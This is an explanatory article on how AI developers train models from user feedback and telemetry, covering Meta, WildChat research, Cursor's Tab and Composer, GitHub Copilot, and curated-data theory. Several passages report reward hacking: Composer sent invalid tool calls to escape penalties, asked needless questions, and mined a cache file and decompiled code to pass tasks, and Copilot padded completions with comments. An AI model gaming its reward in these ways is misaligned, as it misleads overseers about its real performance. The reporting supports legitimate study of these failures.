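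One of the team's experiments came close to measuring how usage steers the next model. The team trained the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. In an A/B test, the model trained on the recent prompts got more use, with depth 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher. For comparison, switching to a better reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by about 1.5%. So what people say to the current version can change how well the next one does, at least in a product where the goal is to keep people chatting. The experiment didn't measure whether either model had gained a skill.

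Reward models also go out of date. One that the team trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the choices in its most recent batch, but with only 56% to 58% of those in three later batches. Guessing would give 50%. Adding new data fixed this each time. In December, for example, accuracy on the newest batch rose from 61.9% to 74.2% after the reward model trained on data from that batch. A developer with few users, or few annotators to read their conversations, would find it harder to keep its reward model current.

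### Which abilities changed

The project's best-known result is a rise in instruction following from 59.2% to 84.8% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. But the rise happened between versions 2 and 7, before the public launch, so large-scale use can't explain it. The original Llama model scored 87.5%, which means the team was mostly recovering an ability its early versions had lost.

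Most other general abilities followed the same pattern:

| Test | Original Llama | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 87.5 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
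| Short programs (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

Scores on knowledge and school maths returned to about their original level. Competition maths recovered only in part, and the score on one of the two programming tests fell from 70.0 in version 8 to 55.8 in version 14. The team mixed Llama's own training data back in to protect general abilities, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. That may explain the recovery better than anything users did, since few people ask Instagram characters to solve competition maths problems.

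The share of the model's replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the annotators, who marked such replies and rewrote some of them. Wrong refusals on the internal test set fell from 19.6% in version 1 to 14.6% in version 15.

Public use had a clearer effect on which language the model replied in. The model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The team built training examples from these failures and corrected its reward model, which had scored English replies too highly. Between versions 13 and 15, the rate at which the model replied in the user's language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi, from 45% to 87% for Hindi in Latin letters and from 58% to 98% for Spanish. The original Llama could probably write in these languages, so the model may have become more reliable at using a skill it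 already had. Someone at Meta still had to notice the problem and act on it, because complaints from Hindi speakers alone would not have corrected the reward model.

### Turning a complaint into a training example

Few people click on hearts or thumbs, but many say what they want changed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used a model to sort users' messages and found that 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request with feedback, such as "make them creative". Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages contained feedback. The 26.5% and 83% figures are much higher than the 4% of conversations in which WildFeedback found a reaction, partly because Jin, Xu and colleagues counted single messages and treated any refinement of a request as feedback.

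Jin and colleagues turned this feedback into pairs of answers. Suppose the shopkeeper says that the chatbot missed a second error. The model rewrites its first answer with this comment in view, and training then treats the rewrite, $y^+$, as better than the original, $y^-$. The method, called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, by maximising

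$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,p)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to that point, and $p$ is a short summary of the user's preferences, based on their other chats. The model gives an answer probability $\pi_\theta$ now and gave it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ before training. The expression grows as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the original. If this works, the next shopkeeper gets both repairs on the first attempt.

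The team also made pairs from requests that drew no feedback. The model wrote 64 answers to each request, a reward model scored them using the user's summary, and the best and worst became a pair.

The rewriting method raised a small Llama model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by a model standing in for the user. A control version trained the same way on answers rewritten without the user's comments reached 46.3%, so the comments account for about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain and training on rewritten answers accounts for the rest. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, the comments added only half a point.

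The method can also improve reasoning, at least with helpful users. Average accuracy on four science and maths tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on conversations in which a simulated user pointed out the first wrong step in a solution. The simulated users relied on expert annotations to find the errors, but real people who ask for help with a maths problem often can't tell which step is wrong.

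### How much of the feedback is misleading

Feedback from real users needs a lot of filtering. When Jin and colleagues left out their quality filter, the gains from the rewriting method shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5 on the test with real users' requests, and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard tests. The filter removed, among other things, any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original.

A small number of unfair complaints can do great damage. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, looked at 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They sorted reactions into levels, left out the unclear ones and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000. Each had a label $y$ from 1 (the user rejected the answer) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). The model predicts the chance that a reaction will be above each level,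 and the reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, for example, the answer gets a reward of 2.6.

Peng and colleagues found that about 572 of the complaints, or about 0.3% of the data, came from people whose requests the chatbot had been right to refuse. With those labels corrected, the smaller of their two reward models chose the proper refusal over a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the correction. On harmless requests, the uncorrected model chose the helpful answer 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the corrected one, so it had apparently learned to favour answering almost anything. Han and colleagues found the same bias in heart reactions. Peng and colleagues could fix it because a written complaint shows what the user is unhappy about, while a missing heart could mean many things.

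Apart from this, the reward models worked fairly well. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than models with 70 billion on a difficult test of whether a reward model can ignore style and choose the correct answer, but it did worse than most on an older general test. Reactions from many people were also more useful than the same number from a few. Peng and colleagues found this by comparing two datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with 10.

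Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They showed a stronger model users' complaints about earlier answers, asked it to rewrite those answers, and trained two small models on the rewrites. These models scored higher than models trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lower in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 instead of 56.2. This may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows such requests less closely.

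Praise is also risky to use as a reward. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average, in part because some users thank a chatbot for breaking its rules.

### What users know that a model judge doesn't

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by asking a strong model to judge answers instead, but they would lose information if users notice faults that the judge misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users do notice such faults, and that studies like Liu's underrate feedback because they use model judges to measure the results.

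The researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a comment explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped, though less, so even the shortest complaints may be worth keeping.

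Giving the models complaints from 1,000 real conversations raised the share of problems they fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. For the cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether that answer was better than the one written without feedback. Gemini chose the answer written with feedback in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. It seemed to give too much credit for improvements in style.

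This is good evidence that users can supply information that a model judge lacks, but the figures for real conversations are not very reliable. Another model decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was much higher on the planted errors, at 0.81. The researchers tested only whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, and didn't train any model on the results.

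If they are right, the filter that Jin and colleagues needed has a drawback, because a reward model that can't recognise a correction may throw out the rewrites a model could learn something new from and keep those it would have scored highly anyway. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the judge the user's comment, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did to check whether a problem was fixed.

People also reveal preferences without writing anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these records to a reward model that otherwise used only the text raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. Few users would agree to have their gaze recorded, but companies can easily record clicks and copying. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026)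 point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that these actions are harder to interpret than a complaint. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may have had no use for a copy, and users copy some kinds of answer more than others. The paper's method estimates which explanation is more likely for each answer before training the reward model.

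### When users thank a model for failing

Users can judge only what they can see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains every night on the day's apparent successes. Very small Qwen models shopped for simulated customers, and a separate model used the customers' reactions to choose which attempts to train on. When attempts were chosen by their true outcome instead, the shopping score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

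One version of the reaction reader counted polite goodbyes as approval. If a customer who got nothing wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!", it recorded a success. Three of five models collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three of these mislabeled failures, and never recovered. A more careful reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the best possible score for two weeks. But it accepted only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 those models had lost most of their gains.

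In Kongsilp's last experiment, the models handled customer service for airlines and shops. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the model sincerely after it had changed the wrong booking or changed nothing. As a result, 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures, and even reading the customers' reactions perfectly wouldn't have helped. The larger model completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad feedback explains only part of the fall. These were tiny models with simulated customers, and a large developer would test a new version before releasing it. But the shopkeeper who thanks a chatbot for a total that is still wrong is in the same position as those customers, and a reward model trained on the thanks would count the wrong total as a good answer.

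## How coding tools train on what developers keep and reject

Programmers usually run the code they accept from a coding tool, and they soon delete or rewrite what doesn't work. This makes them harder to fool than a chatbot's customers, who may thank it without ever finding out that it failed. A code editor can record what programmers keep and change through *telemetry*, the automatic recording of what happens in a product. Coding tool makers therefore get far more reactions than Meta got from hearts, and nobody has to click on a rating. Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains on these records.

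### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing. In 2025 the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned the reactions into rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

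$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor could choose any other threshold $t$ by setting the reward at $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one, which makes the expected reward $p - t$, where $p$ is the chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

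GitHub's Copilot used to handle the same problem with a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter was a small statistical model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. A filter like this can hide bad suggestions but can't improve them, so Cursor decided to train the Tab model instead.

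### Why old reactions are less useful

Cursor used a *policy gradient* method, a kind of reinforcement learning that relies on this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = E_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), and $R$ is the reward for that action. Changing the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the action more probable. Training moves the parameters in this direction after a positive reward and in the opposite direction after a negative one.

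The formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model, as the notation $a \sim \pi_\theta$ indicates. After a single update, the existing logs come from a slightly different model. Suppose the old version offered a certain fix in one case out of 1,000 and the new version offers it in one out of 10. To correct for this, Cursor would have to count each old reaction to the fix 100 times, so a few programmers' reactions could determine whether the model keeps offering it. If the old version never offered the fix, the logs would contain no reactions to it.

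Meta used reward models to fill this gap, while Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per step, which a company with a small product couldn't match.

### Better suggestions or fewer bad ones

The Tab model produced by this training makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). Suppose programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject 49 instead of 70.

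Making fewer suggestions could explain nearly all of this, but only if programmers would have rejected all 21 of the suggestions the model dropped. No real filter is likely to be that accurate. The new model probably withheld some suggestions that people would have accepted and made up for them with better ones elsewhere, though the published figures don't show how many. Cursor could find out by running both models on the same code and comparing only the cases where both make a suggestion.

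Knowing when to suggest nothing is still a useful skill, since a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. But it is a different skill from writing code that the old model couldn't write, and a headline improvement of 28% could come from either.

GitHub has published similar figures for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. It tested each release against the model then in use. The last column below is the product of the first two changes, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that people accept.

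| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The April release was the weakest of the three by acceptance rate, but it was the only one that gave programmers more suggestions they wanted. After complaints about too many suggestions, GitHub trained the May release on more examples in which the right action was to do nothing. Other programmers had asked for a more assertive model, so no single default could satisfy everyone.

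Here, GitHub based the training reward on grades from a large reasoning model, not on whether users accepted the suggestions. The reasoning model graded suggestions against written criteria, which staff revised as they found new kinds of unhelpful edit. Users' behaviour mattered at the end, in the A/B tests. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025, and none was good enough to replace the May model.

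### How the choice of metric changed Copilot

GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. For example, a hypothetical model that mostly closes brackets and finishes words might average 5 characters per suggestion, with programmers accepting 60% of its suggestions and keeping every character. Another might write whole functions of 200 characters, of which programmers accept 25% and then delete half the text. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but it adds an average of only 3 lasting characters per suggestion shown, compared with 25 for the second. The measure a company uses to choose between them therefore determines which skill the released model has.

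GitHub therefore also began to optimise for accepted and retained characters, which are those that remain in the programmer's final code. Its next completion model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The model also responded 35% faster, so some of the extra acceptances may have come from suggestions that arrived before the programmer had typed the line.

Rewarding longer suggestions can encourage padding. An early version trained with reinforcement learning filled its completions with comments, the explanatory notes in a program that the computer ignores, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Measuring how many suggested characters programmers kept might not have revealed the problem, because a programmer in a hurry may well leave a harmless comment in place.

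### A new Composer every five hours

Tab predicts small edits, while Composer, Cursor's *agent*, works through whole tasks in steps, reading files, changing them and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's method to Composer.

Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of its model. It converts the users' actions into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on CursorBench, its own benchmark of real-world programming, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the data come from the version in training or one very close to it. The rewards are still noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make any progress.

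Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with people who used Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes, an edit survival rate of 60%, for example, would rise to about 61.4%.

The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report error margins or how long the test ran. Still, the A/B test is fairly direct evidence that training on users' reactions can change how an agent behaves in ordinary work. It doesn't show that Composer learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Nor can one test show whether small improvements would accumulate if Cursor repeated the cycle for months, or shrink as the easiest faults disappeared.

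### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved *tool calls*, the structured requests an agent sends to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

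Tab's reward for silence helps explain why this worked. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward for trying is $2p - 1$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Discarding an example has about the same effect as a reward of 0, so on a task that difficult, a broken call is the better choice. Cursor had accidentally given Composer the same kind of zero-reward option that it had deliberately built into Tab. It fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

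The second trick was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking a question is right when a request is ambiguous, but this reward favoured asking whenever an edit was risky, and nothing discouraged the model from asking too often. Cursor's monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses with edits. Cursor changed the reward function until the share was stable, but it hasn't published the new formula.

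Meta's teams had the opposite problem, since training on heart reactions halved the number of follow-up questions the model asked. Whether a model asks too much or too little evidently depends on which actions the company rewards and which it forgets to penalise, rather than on a general tendency among users.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with real users but also harder to get away with, because people who want a job done will complain, and each hack then works like a bug report. Their own examples only partly support this. Users may have been annoyed when their tasks failed after a broken tool call, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor had to spot the missing edits itself and rewrite the reward.

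### What real coding sessions contain

Cursor's logs are private, but a public collection gives some idea of what such records hold. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers about 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 707 public GitHub projects, with data up to September 4, 2026. The researchers matched each conversation with the project's history, so they can tell line by line whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

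About 59% of the code that agents produced survived into a *commit*, a change that the programmer saves to the project's history. In the Claude Code sessions analysed, users responded to 45.7% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure. The agents asked for clarification in only 3.4% of turns, which suggests that most of them ask too rarely, unlike Composer, which briefly asked too often.

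The corrections are often very specific. In one session, a user asked the agent to add a short random identifier to a name, told it not to create a separate function for this, and then chose a different default name. Baumann and colleagues call such users "expert nitpickers" and found them in 39% of the sessions they analysed. In another session, a user complained that a list of cards appeared too slowly. The agent sped up the individual cards, but the slow part was the animation of the whole container, and the session ended without a commit. A record of surviving code would show that the edit failed but not the reason, which is in the user's message.

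Telemetry about edits also doesn't capture some of the agent's work. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code. A good explanation may not lead to an edit, so a reward based on edits can't reflect it.

Code can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call *vibe coding*. The share of such sessions, averaged over two weeks, rose from 18% in February to 53% in early September. Using Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, they found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.12 in commits written by people alone. The projects may differ in other ways, so the agents may not account for the whole gap. But all of these vulnerabilities were in code that people had kept. If Cursor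 rewarded only survival, a surviving function with a hidden security hole would get the same reward as a safe one. This problem probably gets worse as programmers read less of what they commit.

### What real users add to simulated tasks

Developers train coding agents mainly in RL environments, which they build or buy. Cursor made 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one called feature deletion, in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to write it again. The program's existing tests then show whether the new code works, so nobody has to judge the answer.

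These tasks can also lead to reward hacking. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file from another tool and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Users never see these training runs, so they could not have caught either case. Cursor found both with agent-based monitoring tools.

Simulations are weakest at imitating the person who gives the instructions. A copy of a program behaves much like the original, but a simulated user won't be vague, change course or lose patience quite as a real one does. Jackson and colleagues see the involvement of real users as the main advantage of training on live sessions. In the animation complaint, for example, a test suite could have confirmed that the agent's code ran without showing that the agent had changed the wrong animation.

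GitHub first trained its next-edit model on *pull requests*, finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a general model with no extra training. Pull requests leave out abandoned attempts, the order of edits, and nearly all the moments when the code was best left alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from employees who volunteered, and a model trained on those did better than the general models. A smaller set of good recordings also worked better than a larger, less selective one.

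### When a task takes hours

Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, which suits a five-hour training cycle. An agent that works in the background for eight hours would finish after Cursor had replaced the version that started the job. Cursor would get fewer reactions, and more of them would apply to an outdated model, but each would be clearer because the user would be judging a finished result. Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting their method to this kind of feedback.

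Long tasks also make it harder to work out which step deserves the reward. A task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a tool that doesn't exist will hardly affect the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with such mistakes by adding a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it had with the hint, for that step only. A user's complaint could in principle serve as the hint, much as Jin and colleagues used complaints to rewrite chatbot answers, but Cursor describes the method only with hints it constructs itself.

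Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If it trained two copies of the same model with equal compute, each on a different company's sessions, the difference between them would fit the earlier definition of steering by usage almost exactly. No one has published such a comparison yet.

### How much of Composer is Cursor's work

Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When reports of this appeared in March 2026, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the arrangement was part of an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining to add coding knowledge, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer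 2*, the better the model became at predicting text during the continued pretraining, the more it gained from reinforcement learning.

That makes it hard to credit users with much of Composer's ability. If Composer 2 fixes a difficult bug, the necessary knowledge may have come from Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor's additional code or a simulated task. The A/B results above don't help, because Cursor measured them on Composer 1.5. Comparing Composer 2 with 2.5 holds the starting model fixed, but Cursor changed the tasks, the amount of training and the learning methods between them. A fair test would train two copies of Kimi K2.5 in the same way, except that only one would receive rewards from real users.

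### Training with SpaceXAI

Cursor's data now feed into a much larger project. In April 2026 it partnered with SpaceXAI, and on August 14 Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had finished buying it. The first model Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together, Grok 4.5, was released on July 8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI was pitching the model more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot.

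Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering existing software and developers' interactions with agents. Tab learns from whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, while Grok 4.5 could use the same records to learn from the whole session, including how the programmer described the problem and what the agent tried before finding a solution.

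The two companies also mixed in research papers, science and maths problems and other professional work, because they wanted a broader model than Composer. For reinforcement learning, engineers specified problems and how to check the answers, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environments. Cursor describes this as one way the previous model sped up work on the next, so a model can help train its successor independently of how customers use it. Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench is of limited use as evidence, because an old copy of Cursor's code accidentally ended up in the training data.

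The newest joint model, Grok 4.7, came out on September 21. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports these gains over Grok 4.6, which was only about six weeks old:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (CursorBench 4.0) | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Multi-hour terminal work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Legal work (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 15.8% | 19.6% |
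| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 48.5% | 56.7% |

SpaceXAI attributes the gains to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. The jump in multi-hour terminal work is consistent with that weighting. Clinical reasoning also improved by eight points, which is more likely to have come from extra compute than from programmers' sessions. Cursor's users may have contributed to the programming gains, but nothing published shows how much.

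On November 30, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". It already used that name for the coding tool whose uploads Musk had promised to delete. The app still offers other companies' models, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. OpenAI had reportedly planned to cut off access to its models on November 12, then extended access without setting an end date. If OpenAI does withdraw, more programmers may switch to Grok inside the app, which would give SpaceX more data on how they respond to its own model. But some programmers chose Cursor because it let them use any company's models, and if they leave, SpaceX will stop receiving data from them.

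## How users' selection of outputs acts as an unstated reward function

A programmer who stops using Cursor may still publish code that an AI model wrote, and any AI developer can collect it from the web. Because people tend to publish what worked, their choices can shape later models without a thumbs-up or any telemetry. This has been happening since at least GPT-3.5, whose training data, according to Corrêa and colleagues, included web text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

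Suppose a chatbot's spreadsheet formulas work 60% of the time, and users post 10% of the working ones on forums but only 1% of the broken ones (these numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 formulas, they post 60 that work and 4 that don't, so about 94% of the posted formulas work. A model trained on those posts would learn from formulas that work far more often than the chatbot's usual output. The users' choices in effect reward working formulas, so they act as an *implicit reward function*, a preference that training optimises although nobody wrote it down.

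### Picking the best of several outputs

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out what such selection does over many rounds of training. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images.

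In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

where $r(x)$ measures how much users like an output. With two outputs, this is the same rule that InstructGPT's reward model used. The developer then trains the next model only on the outputs that users picked. If $K$ is very large, the next model produces output $x$ with probability

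$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{E[e^{r}]}$$

Here $E[e^r]$ is the average of $e^r$ over the current model's outputs, so an output becomes more common if its $e^r$ is above average. In the forum example, the posting rates take the place of $e^r$. Users post working formulas ten times as often as broken ones, so the reward for a working formula is higher by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

Even a mild preference compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose 10% of a model's answers include a worked example, and this gives them a reward advantage of 0.5. A user choosing between an answer with an example and one without would pick the one with the example 62% of the time. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the odds of a worked example by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Five rounds raise the odds from $1/9$ to $e^{2.5}/9 \approx 1.35$, so about 57.5% of answers then include a worked example.

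The change is slower when users have fewer outputs to choose from. With $K = 2$, a share $p$ becomes

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\sigma(0.5)$$

When only one of two answers has a worked example, the user picks it 62% of the time. If 10% of answers have a worked example and pairs are drawn at random, both answers have one in 1% of pairs, and only one does in 18%. After one round of selection, 12.2% of the chosen answers have a worked example.

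| Share of answers with a worked example | Choice of 2 | Choice of 4 | Choice of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| After 1 round | 12.2% | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| After 3 rounds | 17.9% | 24.5% | 33.2% |
| After 5 rounds | 25.7% | 40.2% | 57.5% |

Ferbach and colleagues also show that this process is closely related to ordinary preference training. InstructGPT's training maximised a reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and the ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Selection with a very large $K$ multiplies it by $e^{r}$ in every round, or by $e^{tr}$ after $t$ rounds. The two are equal when $\beta = 1/t$, so five rounds of selection are equivalent to preference training with a penalty strength of 0.2, and ten rounds to a strength of 0.1. The effective penalty gets weaker with every round, even if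 nobody at the company decides to weaken it.

### Why outputs become more alike

How quickly the outputs improve depends on how much they differ in quality. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$E_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; E_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that any of the original model's outputs can get. If users like all the outputs equally, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing. If they like some much more than others, the average rises quickly. As the popular outputs take over, the variance shrinks, and in the end only outputs with the highest reward are left. An answer that most users like slightly less than another disappears along with the bad ones.

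Like a thumbs-up, selection can't reward an output that the model never produces, so in the formula a probability of zero stays at zero. But the theory assumes that each new model exactly copies the mix of outputs that users selected, whereas real models generalise from their examples and may produce new outputs.

The researchers tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred airplanes, the generator's output collapsed towards airplanes over ten rounds. In another run, the reward was an image classifier's confidence about a picture, whatever its class. The ten classes' shares of the output still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A preference that seems neutral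 between subjects can therefore push some of them out.

Adding original data to each round slows this down. If half of every training set is original data, the share of answers with a worked example levels off at about 19%, even when $K$ is very large. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up higher than at the start, and that the model can drift only a limited amount if selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. For example, if users choose from four outputs and a fifth of the data is selected, no output can ever become more than four times as likely as it was at the start. Above $1/K$ the proof gives no limit, but the model may still be stable. In the confidence experiment, mixing real images with selected ones kept the classes roughly equal while the reward rose.

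### When users disagree

The results so far assume that all users have the same taste. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that the average reward also rises when users have different tastes and choose somewhat erratically. But the average can rise while some users lose the outputs they liked.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied two groups that select outputs and have different favourites. They prove that both kinds of output can survive without any original data, as long as the groups' favourites are different enough and neither group makes too small a share of the selections.

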